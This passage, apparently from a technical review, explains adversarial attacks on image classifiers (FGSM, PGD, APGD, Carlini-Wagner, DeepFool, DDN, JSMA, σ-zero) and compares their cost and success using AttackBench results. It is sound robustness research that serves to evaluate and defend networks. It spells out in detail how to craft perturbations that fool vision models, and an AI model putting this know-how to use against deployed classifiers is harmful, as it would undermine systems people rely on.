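sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Under L∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so every value with a non-zero gradient changes by the same magnitude. Under L2, q is 2 and the changes are proportional to the gradient. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole change goes to the value with the largest gradient. The L1 step therefore resembles an L0 attack with k = 1, except that it ignores how far the value can change before leaving its allowed range.

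The gradient is the only part of these formulas that takes much computation. Once the attacker has it, taking signs, rescaling or picking the k largest products is simple arithmetic on n numbers. One-step L2 and L0 attacks therefore take about as much computation as FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues list the L2 version beside FGSM among their one-step methods, which they define as those that compute only one gradient.

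Changing an attack's goal can increase the computation it needs, even if the norm stays the same. Huang and colleagues also tested an L2 attack that finds the nearest wrong label. It needs a separate gradient for every class, so on handwritten digits it takes ten times as much computation as the L2 attack that uses one gradient of the loss, but it was only slightly more effective.

### FGSM

FGSM is the L∞ step applied once:

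x′ = x + ε·sign(g), with the result clipped to between 0 and 1.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts its sign from the input, which makes that label more likely.

FGSM's early results are mainly of historical interest, because the budgets were large and the networks had no defence. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that, on MNIST with an ε of 0.25, the attack produced error rates of 99.9 per cent for a shallow classifier and 89.4 per cent for a deeper network. Training the deeper network on FGSM images cut its error rate under the attack to 17.9 per cent.

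On full-size photographs, FGSM soon stops improving as the limit rises. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports FGSM attacks on Inception v3, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and limits from 2 to 128 grey levels. A limit of 2 levels halved the network's accuracy, which then stayed roughly level up to a limit of 32 and approached zero only near 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. The direction that raises the loss fastest at the original image evidently works less well further from it.

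### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to move a short distance, compute the gradient again and correct the course. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, and others call it iterative gradient sign. Starting from x₀ = x, each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ and α is the step size. The clipping keeps every value within ε of the original and within the valid range.

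Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level. They took 1.25ε steps for small limits and ε + 4 for larger ones, which makes 10 steps at a limit of 8 levels and 20 at 16. They chose these numbers to let a pixel reach the limit while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Each step takes one gradient evaluation, so the attack needs 10 or 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

Over several gradient-sign steps, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign changes until it reaches its limit, where clipping holds it. A pixel whose gradient changes sign reverses direction and may finish with little or no change, so the steps don't simply add up to a larger FGSM perturbation.

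Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same procedure in more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point inside the permitted region and can run it several times from different points. (The name is a little confusing, since an attacker climbs the loss. Descending the negative of the loss comes to the same thing.)

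The step size α times the number of steps must be at least ε, or a pixel that starts at its original value can't reach the limit. If α is too large, pixels jump back and forth across the best point. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels with a limit of 8, so a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves the rest for corrections. They took the sign of the gradient partly because it makes α easier to choose. A sign step moves every pixel by α however steep the loss is, while a step proportional to the raw gradient would be tiny where the loss is nearly flat. Dividing the gradient by its L2 length solves the same problem for an L2 attack, because every step then has length α.

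An attacker who only needs a wrong label can stop as soon as one appears. The forward pass for the next gradient also gives the current label, so checking during the run takes no extra computation. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it still labelled 56.1 per cent of images correctly after FGSM. An attacker who tried FGSM first, then ran a 20-step attack only on the images still labelled correctly, would average about 12 gradient evaluations per image (1 + 0.561 × 20). At that rate, 1,800 video frames would take about 22,000 evaluations instead of 36,000.

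**Restarts.** A run can end at a point where no small step helps, although a better perturbation exists elsewhere in the permitted region. Starting again from another random point may find it, but each restart requires another full run. On a resistant MNIST network, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2 per cent, and 20 runs of 100 steps, 50 times as many steps in total, reduced it to 89.3 per cent. Mądry and colleagues also attacked a few individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, so extra restarts against such networks probably help little.

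### Returning to the permitted region

After each step, PGD replaces the perturbation with the nearest one that the budget allows, an operation called projection. Suppose a step has produced δ = (0.12, −0.04, 0.03, 0), which has an L2 length of 0.13:

| Limit | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | Clip each value to between −ε and ε | (0.1, −0.04, 0.03, 0) |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | Multiply all values by ε/‖δ‖₂ | (0.092, −0.031, 0.023, 0) |
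| L0, k = 1 | Keep the k largest changes and erase the rest | (0.12, 0, 0, 0) |

Under L2, PGD steps along g/‖g‖₂ instead of sign(g) and rescales the perturbation instead of clipping it. The rest of the loop is the same as under L∞. Rescaling can shrink every change because one was large, whereas clipping affects only the values that exceed the limit. Twenty steps take 20 gradient evaluations under L∞ or L2.

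Projection under L0 also takes little compute, since it only requires finding the k largest of n numbers, but it works badly with small steps. Suppose the attacker has already changed k pixels by 0.5 each, and the gradient is now largest at a different pixel. A step of 0.01 changes that pixel less than the others, so the projection immediately undoes the change. The same thing happens on the next step, and the attack can remain stuck with its first choice of pixels. L0 attacks therefore need another way to revise that choice, a difference between the norms that comparing compute per step doesn't reveal.

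### What a single step loses

Single-step attacks fall furthest behind iterative ones when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner compared FGSM with iterative gradient sign on undefended networks. They searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image and counted an attack as successful however large that ε was, so a tight limit on ε can't explain FGSM's failures.

| Images | Target label | FGSM | Iterative gradient sign |
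|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Random | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0% | 98% |

In the few cases where FGSM reached a random ImageNet target label, it needed an average change of 0.064, or about 16 grey levels. The iterative attack needed 0.01, or two to three levels. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks succeeded on every ImageNet image with an average change of about one level. The 2 per cent figure therefore reflects how poorly a single step steers towards one label out of a thousand, not how often it causes errors.

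Searching over ε takes much less computation with FGSM than with the iterative attack. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, which is the same for every ε, so trying another size takes one more forward pass. The iterative attack follows a different path under each limit, so it must be rerun for each ε.

With an L∞ limit of 16 grey levels, Kurakin and colleagues measured an error rate of 65 per cent for FGSM on Inception v3, which misclassifies about 22 per cent of clean images. The basic iterative method, which is also untargeted, reached 78 per cent with 20 gradient evaluations. A third attack used the same limit and number of evaluations to push each image towards the label that the network considered least likely, and it reached 100 per cent. Changing the goal therefore raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for going from 1 step to 20.

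Extra steps strengthen attacks steadily but modestly against networks trained to resist them. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3 per cent of clean images, 56.1 per cent after FGSM, 50.0 per cent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent after 20 steps. FGSM, with one gradient evaluation, caused about three-quarters of the loss of accuracy that 20 steps of PGD caused.

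Besides being faster, single-step attacks can transfer to other models at least as well as iterative ones. When Kurakin and colleagues tested images made for one Inception v3 network on another copy, trained separately, the error rate was 52 per cent for FGSM, 51 per cent for the basic iterative method and 32 per cent for the least-likely-label attack. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks exploit the details of one particular network. An attacker who can't see the target model and works from a substitute may therefore gain nothing from taking more steps.

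### Why one step fails on a curved loss

The straight-line approximation ignores curvature, which is how the gradient changes from place to place. According to a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), a single step under either L∞ or L2 achieves the best possible loss to within an error of order ε². Doubling ε doubles the predicted gain but roughly quadruples the error. Under either norm, one step is therefore nearly optimal for tiny budgets but becomes unreliable as the budget grows.

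For L2, there is an exact description of what the single step gets wrong. If the loss curves upwards throughout the permitted region, the best perturbation satisfies

δ = ε·g(x + δ)/‖g(x + δ)‖₂,

where g(x + δ) is the gradient at the perturbed image. The one-step attack uses the gradient at x instead. An attacker can treat its answer as a first guess, compute the gradient there, form a new δ and repeat. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives a condition under which this settles on a single answer: 2ε times the largest curvature in the region, divided by the length of the gradient at x, must be less than 1. A bigger budget or a more sharply curved loss makes the condition harder to meet, and a steeper slope makes it easier. Real networks needn't curve upwards everywhere, so the condition is a guide and not a guarantee.

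Training on one-step attacks can make the problem much worse. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an Inception v3 network trained this way. A single step achieved 19 per cent of the loss that an iterative attack achieved on the same images for an ordinary network, and 7 per cent for the trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss had not flattened near the images. The loss had become sharply curved there, and the gradient at the original image pointed the wrong way. Training had weakened the one-step attack without making the network much more resistant to other perturbations.

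Tramèr and colleagues found a very cheap way round this. They first moved every value up or down by ε/2 at random, then computed the gradient at the new point and spent the other ε/2 on a sign step. On a truly linear loss this would be foolish, because about half of the random moves cancel the useful ones and the expected gain halves. The table gives error rates at about 16 grey levels for attacks aimed at the least likely label:

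| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained network, a random move was a better start than a move along the gradient. This is a good reason for PGD's random starting point, which requires no gradient evaluations.

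FGSM can also fail because its perturbations are too predictable. One of the networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images correctly classified 76.6 per cent of clean photographs and 87.0 per cent of those attacked with FGSM at 16 levels. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared under iterative attacks, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

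### Automatic step sizes

The attacker still has to choose PGD's step size, α, and a poor choice wastes computation. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer doesn't necessarily make it stronger. An attacker can try several step sizes, but each one requires a full run.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated the choice. Their attack, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the L∞ region, to explore widely. It then checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

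- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has found no higher loss since.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far and searches more finely around it. It also adds momentum by combining three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which smooths out sudden changes in direction. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary PGD.

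Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, so an attacker can usually do slightly better with one run of APGD than by running all six versions and keeping the best. APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00 per cent, compared with 54.84 per cent for the most successful single version of PGD. APGD also gave the best results most often on networks trained to resist L2 attacks, so automatic step sizes are useful for L2 attacks too.

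When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero. A sign step ignores the size of each gradient entry, but the computer may round a very small entry to exactly zero. Its sign is then zero too, so the pixel doesn't change, whatever the step size. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that takes the difference between the network's score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one, and divides it by the gap between its highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes a network look more certain without changing its answers, but it doesn't change this loss. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30 per cent, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67 per cent. With the new loss and five restarts, it reduced accuracy to 44.50 per cent under the same L∞ limit.

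## How attacks minimise L2 or L0 distortion

FGSM and PGD start from a fixed budget, whereas some of the earliest attacks on neural networks searched for the smallest perturbation that works. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. Later L2 attacks differ mostly in how they balance a small distortion against the need to fool the model. L0 attacks must also choose which pixels to change.

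### Balancing distortion against misclassification

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition that the model must output the label y* with a loss, and minimised

c‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, y*), with pixel values within [0, 1].

They used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel value in range. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They repeated the optimisation with different values of c to find the perturbation with the least distortion. The paper describes this as finding the smallest c that works, but c multiplies the distortion here, so the least distortion comes from the largest c that works. According to the paper, the method would be exact if the loss were convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Neural network losses aren't convex, so the result is an approximation.

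The attack fooled every network tested, on every image. For 64 photographs, the root-mean-square distortion averaged 0.0065, or less than two grey levels per pixel value. On handwritten digits, perturbations of about 0.06 on the same scale reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, while with random noise of size 1 it was still right about half the time.

The attack was slow, however. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds on a laptop for one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM on the same network. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the computation required had made it impractical to train networks on adversarial images.

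### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the two-part objective but replaced the loss, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixels valid. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is zero once the model assigns the target label and positive before that. The constant c now multiplies the misclassification term instead of the distortion.

They compared seven versions of f on handwritten digits. The one they chose uses the network's raw scores, called logits, before the final layer converts them into probabilities:

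f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, 0).

With random target labels, this version always succeeded, with an average L2 distortion of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the loss most often suggested previously, also always succeeded, but its average distortion was 4.35. Three versions built from probabilities failed on roughly half the targets.

Carlini and Wagner trace the failures to the constant c. Near the original image, the probability of the target label is almost zero and hardly changes, so c must be very large for the attack to have any effect. For one of the probability-based losses, c averaged about a million. As the image approaches the decision boundary, the probability rises steeply, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distortion term. The target's raw score changes almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, so a single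 value of c can work for the whole run.

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack uses a change of variables. It writes each pixel value of the attacked image as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every choice of wᵢ gives a valid pixel, and the optimiser can adjust wᵢ freely. This suits the optimiser Adam, which carries momentum from one step to the next, because clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt that momentum. If the pixels are clipped inside the objective instead, a value pushed past the limit may stay stuck because its gradient is zero.

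With the chosen f and random targets, the well-known tanh change of variables gave a distortion of 3.47, only slightly more than the 3.41 from clipping after each step. Clipping inside the objective gave 4.11.

Carlini and Wagner's attack finds perturbations so small that rounding to whole grey levels can undo them when the image is saved. They therefore rounded the result and, where rounding had spoiled the attack, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this repair never failed. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 seldom needs such a repair because it changes pixel values by about 25 levels.

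Carlini and Wagner found that the best choice of c is usually the smallest value for which the attack succeeds, which they located by binary search. In 70 per cent of cases, the distortion at this value was within 5 per cent of the lowest they found for any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each. That makes 200,000 gradient evaluations for one image and one target label, 10,000 times as many as a 20-step PGD attack. According to a footnote, Adam came within 5 per cent of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92 per cent of the time, so 20,000 evaluations would usually have given nearly the same answer. The attack can also start from several random points near the image, which multiplies the number of evaluations by the number of starting points.

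The figure of 200,000 is for a careful experiment, and an attacker can manage with much less. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues cut the attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, including the search over c.

### L2 attacks without the search

**DeepFool.** The attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has no constant c, because it computes the distance to the decision boundary directly. Suppose a model has two labels and chooses between them by the sign of a linear score, s(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is where the score is zero, and the shortest L2 route to it is

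δ = −s(x)·w/‖w‖₂².

For example, take a four-pixel image with a score of 0.05 and weights w = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0). The formula gives δ = (−0.095, 0.048, −0.024, 0), whose length of 0.109 is the smallest that reaches the boundary.

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and moves to the predicted boundary. Because the network isn't actually linear, DeepFool then computes new gradients and repeats the step until the label changes. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong label and moves towards the nearest. These estimates require a gradient for every label at every step, or ten gradients per step on CIFAR-10. Finally, DeepFool lengthens the whole perturbation by 2 per cent, because the steps tend to end on the boundary.

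The attack usually finished in fewer than three steps. It took four to six times as long as FGSM on digits and CIFAR-10, and about ten times as long on ImageNet. Computing gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet labels would have taken far longer, so the researchers probably considered only some of them. The attack was more than 30 times faster than L-BFGS on every network where they timed both, and its perturbations were slightly smaller.

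DeepFool's advantage over FGSM in distortion is harder to judge. Its perturbations were about a fifth as long under L2 on the small images and less than a tenth as long on ImageNet. But FGSM isn't designed to keep L2 small, and the researchers used a single ε for each dataset and network, the smallest that fooled the model on 90 per cent of images, so most images were perturbed more than they needed to be.

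DeepFool also has an L∞ version, which divides by the L1 norm of the weights and moves every pixel by the same amount:

δ = −s(x)·sign(w)/‖w‖₁.

In the four-pixel example, this gives (−0.071, 0.071, −0.071, 0). The largest change falls from 0.095 to 0.071, while the L2 length rises from 0.109 to 0.124. Both versions need the same gradients. FGSM's perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's in L∞.

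DeepFool always moves towards the boundary that looks nearest and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It did poorly against resistant networks in tests by Rony and colleagues. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, its successful perturbations had an average length of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN, Rony and colleagues' own attack.

**DDN.** The name stands for decoupled direction and norm. The gradient determines the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length, ε. Each step works as follows:

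1. Compute the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, scale it to length α and add it to δ.
2. If the image before this step already fooled the model, reduce ε by 5 per cent. If not, increase it by 5 per cent.
3. Rescale δ to length ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

PGD under L2 rescales a perturbation only when it is longer than the limit, whereas DDN rescales it up or down to a new length ε at every step. The image therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the gradient steps turn the perturbation towards a place where the boundary is closer. A decrease followed by an increase multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε shrinks slightly with each back-and-forth crossing. The attack returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the model.

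Rony and colleagues start with ε = 1 and reduce α from 1 to 0.01 over the run. They chose 5 per cent steps for ε so that 100 successive reductions could bring it down to about 0.006, enough to reach the smallest change an image file can hold, which is a change of one grey level in one value. They also round the image to whole grey levels at every step, so no separate repair is needed.

Whether ε grows or shrinks depends only on the label, so the attack needs no constant to weigh the loss against the distortion. This is also why cross-entropy, which caused Carlini and Wagner trouble, works well enough here. The table compares untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, all run on the same graphics card. The Carlini-Wagner attack used up to nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each.

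| Images | Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Average L2 distortion | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 1.396 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 0.154 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

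Both attacks took about 6 milliseconds per gradient evaluation on ImageNet, so nearly all the difference in running time comes from the number of evaluations. DDN failed on 0.4 per cent of the ImageNet photographs with 100 steps and on none with 300. The much longer attack found smaller perturbations only on handwritten digits, where the gap was under 5 per cent. DDN also ranked first among L2 attacks in AttackBench.

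The Carlini-Wagner attack takes tens of thousands of gradient evaluations because of how it searches, while another L2 attack solves the same minimum-norm problem in 100. These results undermine the usual argument that L2 attacks require a lot of computation.

### Choosing which pixels to change

Under L0, the attacker must choose which pixels to change as well as their new values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of them. In a linear model, each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker can take the ones with the largest effect. In a network, the effect of one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the best pair may not include the best single pixel, and ranking pixels one by one can miss it.

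Practical L0 attacks don't try every set of pixels. They start with no pixels and add some, start with every pixel and remove some, or replace the count of changed pixels with a smooth function that an optimiser can minimise.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which builds up a set of pixels to change. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each of the network's outputs changes with each input. The attack uses it to compute a saliency map, which scores pixels by how much brightening them would raise the target label's output and lower the other labels' outputs. The score is the product of these two effects, or zero if either has the wrong sign.

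Few single pixels pass this test, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs. In the paper's example, brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other labels at a rate of 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the target at a rate of 0.5 and the other labels at a rate of 6. Neither pixel passes alone, but together they raise the target at a rate of 4.5 and lower the other labels at a rate of 5.9.

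The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and picks another pair, until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. It never restores a pixel it has changed, so an early mistake stays in the final image. In 270,000 targeted attacks on handwritten digits, with a limit of 14.5 per cent of the pixels, JSMA succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time. Successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7 per cent of the time.

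A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels to score at each step. Groups of three would allow better choices, but there are 80 million of them. On a 299 × 299 colour image, even pairs are too many. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations per step, which counts each pair of colour values twice, though half that would still be a lot. Even after making a public version of JSMA 50 times faster, they could not run it on ImageNet. It ran without the pair search, but its success rate fell sharply, so they recorded it as failing on every image.

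JSMA's saliency map needs only two gradients, one of the target's score and one of the sum of all the scores. Almost all of the work is the billions of arithmetic operations on those gradients, so counting gradient evaluations would make JSMA seem to need little computation on ImageNet.

**Removing pixels from a set.** Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts by running their L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates how much each pixel contributed to fooling the model, by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient, and fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack can no longer fool the model.

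The gradient matters in this estimate. When Carlini and Wagner removed the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, the final perturbation had 1.5 times as many pixels. The gradient-based method avoids the pair search but doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of pixels, because a pixel removed early might have been useful later.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs a full L2 attack for every pixel it removes. To save time, they start each run from the previous solution, which is usually very close to the next one, and they begin with a tiny c and double it until the attack works. This made the L0 attack about as fast as a single run of the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it remained substantially slower on ImageNet.

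With random target labels on handwritten digits, the attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. (These JSMA averages are higher than 32 partly because Carlini and Wagner counted successes of any size.) On ImageNet, where theirs was the first published targeted L0 attack, the averages depended heavily on the goal:

| Goal | Average pixels changed | Share of the image |
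|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 48 | 0.05% |
| Random target label | 410 | 0.5% |
| Least likely label | 5,200 | 5.8% |

The attack succeeded every time in all three cases. With the same norm and network, it changed more than eight times as many pixels when it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label as when any wrong label would do.

An attacker without gradients can also reduce the number of changed pixels. Zhou and colleagues' method first finds a small L2 perturbation using only the model's labels. It then erases random parts of the perturbation, checks whether the image still fools the model, and uses the results to score how dispensable each change is. On handwritten digits this left 47 per cent of the pixels untouched, but the other 53 per cent is still far more than the handful that white-box L0 attacks need to change.

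**A smooth substitute for counting.** The σ-zero attack of Cinà and colleagues, whose current version dates from 2025, lets an ordinary optimiser reduce the number of changes. It replaces L0 with

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ), where σ = 0.001.

A large change counts as nearly 1 and a very small one as nearly 0. For example, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. This sum varies smoothly and has a useful gradient, unlike a true count.

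The attack minimises a misclassification loss plus this sum divided by n. The loss is at least 1 while the model gives the correct label and exactly 0 once it doesn't, and the second term never exceeds 1. The optimiser therefore works mainly on fooling the model until the label is wrong, then only on reducing the sum. If the correct label returns, the loss does too, and the optimiser goes back to fooling the model. This switching replaces the search over c.

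When Cinà and colleagues tested the smooth sum without the other parts of the attack, it made small changes to every value, all of which count towards L0. σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises when the image fools the model, which removes more changes, and falls when it doesn't.

PGD under L0 can get stuck with its first choice of pixels because a small step towards a new pixel is immediately undone. σ-zero starts with larger steps, which move the value with the largest gradient by up to 1, the whole pixel range, so a new value can pass the threshold τ in one step. The steps shrink as the attack proceeds. Once they are smaller than τ, no new value can pass the threshold, and the optimiser can only adjust or drop the ones it already has.

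A σ-zero run of 1,000 steps makes about 2,000 passes through the network. On an undefended ImageNet network, its median successful perturbation changed 5 values, and it took 1.18 seconds per image. The closest competitor, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original, changed 7 values. It also made about 2,000 passes but took 231.67 seconds, so nearly all its time went on calculations outside the network. The L0 attack of Pintor and colleagues was faster, at 0.73 seconds, but changed 12 values. AttackBench also ranked σ-zero first for L0.

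These counts can't be compared with Carlini and Wagner's 48 pixels because they come from a different network and are median counts of colour values, not average counts of whole pixels.

Cinà and colleagues also ran σ-zero as a fixed-budget attack, which stops as soon as it fools the model within a set number of changed values. With a budget of 100 values on the same ImageNet network, it succeeded on 99.7 per cent of images and used about 190 passes and 0.06 seconds per image. The minimum-norm version needed ten times as many passes and took about 20 times as long. Both versions use L0 and the same update rule, so the fixed-budget version is faster because it doesn't have to find the smallest change. However, a budget of 100 is generous, since half the images need 5 or fewer changed values. On a resistant CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 24 values, the attack averaged 650 passes and succeeded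 on 77 per cent of images.

### Why minimising L∞ is awkward too

Finding the smallest L∞ perturbation is not easy, which suggests that L∞ attacks do not inherently take little computation. Carlini and Wagner tried the obvious method, replacing the squared L2 length in their objective with L∞, and got very poor results.

L∞ distortion is harder to minimise by gradient descent than L2 because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The distortion term reduces only the first change, while the misclassification term may still be increasing the second. After the next step, the second pixel's change may be 0.5 and the first's 0.499. The distortion term then reduces the second change while the first grows again, and the two can keep alternating with hardly any progress. An image has thousands of pixel values that can do this. With L2, the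 gradient acts on every changed pixel at once, in proportion to the change.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the largest change with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

c·f(x + δ) + the sum of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0) over all pixel values.

(The paper leaves out the absolute value signs, but large decreases have to count as well.) The threshold τ starts at 1, where it restricts nothing. Whenever the optimiser finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can't get all the changes below τ. The attack also has to find a suitable c for each threshold, which it again does by doubling.

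The attack takes 42 reductions to lower τ from 1 to 0.013, the average distortion it reached for random targets on CIFAR-10. Each round is short because it starts from the previous solution. Carlini and Wagner say the whole attack is about as fast as their L2 attack run from a single starting point, so choosing L∞ saves no time within this family of attacks.

It also improved little on iterative gradient sign with a search over ε, which reached 0.014 on the same task. When Carlini and Wagner used the easiest target label for each CIFAR-10 image, the simpler attack did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092. Their attack was clearly stronger on ImageNet with random targets, at 0.006 against 0.01.

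Other ways of minimising L∞ avoid the oscillation. DeepFool's L∞ version uses a formula to compute a change of equal size for every pixel, and a search over ε keeps the usual clipping.

### What Carlini and Wagner said about running time

Carlini and Wagner's remarks on speed are an early source for the belief that optimisation attacks take a lot of computation. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks under the same norms, and 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their improved version of JSMA.

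They didn't consider any of these attacks too slow to use, since none took more than a few minutes on any image. That is reasonable for single photographs, but at three minutes a frame, a one-minute video with 1,800 frames would take 90 hours if the attacker processed the frames one after another.

Carlini and Wagner didn't publish exact running times because the programs weren't comparable, and they thought "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". Their L2 attack could process hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they hadn't written their L0 and L∞ attacks that way. Their version of FGSM also ran in parallel, while JSMA did not. They were right to be cautious, because the speed-up from parallel processing alone was as large as the gap they reported between their attacks and the earlier ones.

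## Cost and success when attacks get equal computation

Carlini and Wagner didn't report exact running times because their programs weren't comparable. AttackBench comes closest to the comparison they wanted. In it, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on the same images and networks, with the same limit on computation. The implementations came from six software libraries and the attacks' original code.

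AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. AttackBench takes the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, whereas many libraries return only the last one. All the attacks are untargeted. Nearly all use their default settings, so a low score can result from poor defaults as well as a poor method.

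For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the computation limit also covers the ten-run search for the smallest ε, which started at 1/255 for L∞, 1 for L2 and 100 changed values for L0. "PGD" here therefore means about ten runs of 100 steps, not the single run of about 20 steps that people usually mean.

### The optimality score

AttackBench ranks attacks by how close they come to the best result that all of them achieved together. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. These perturbations define an imaginary best attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which this attack reduces the network's accuracy to zero. Plotting accuracy against budget gives a curve for each attack, and a smaller area under the curve means a stronger attack. If A is the network's accuracy on clean images, the score is

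(A·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (A·ε₀ − area for the best attack).

The score runs from 0, for an attack that never works, to 1, or 100 per cent, for one that always matches the best perturbation. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the best perturbations for them have sizes 2 and 4. An attack that finds perturbations of sizes 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, while the best attack has an area of 3. Since ε₀ is 4, the attack scores (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50 per cent.

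If we add a third image for which every attack needs a perturbation of size 40, the same attack scores 99 per cent, although it does no better on the first two. Cinà and colleagues intend something like this, since they want gentler penalties on networks that are hard to fool. But it means we can't tell from a score of 97 under L∞ and 92 under L2 which norm is easier to attack.

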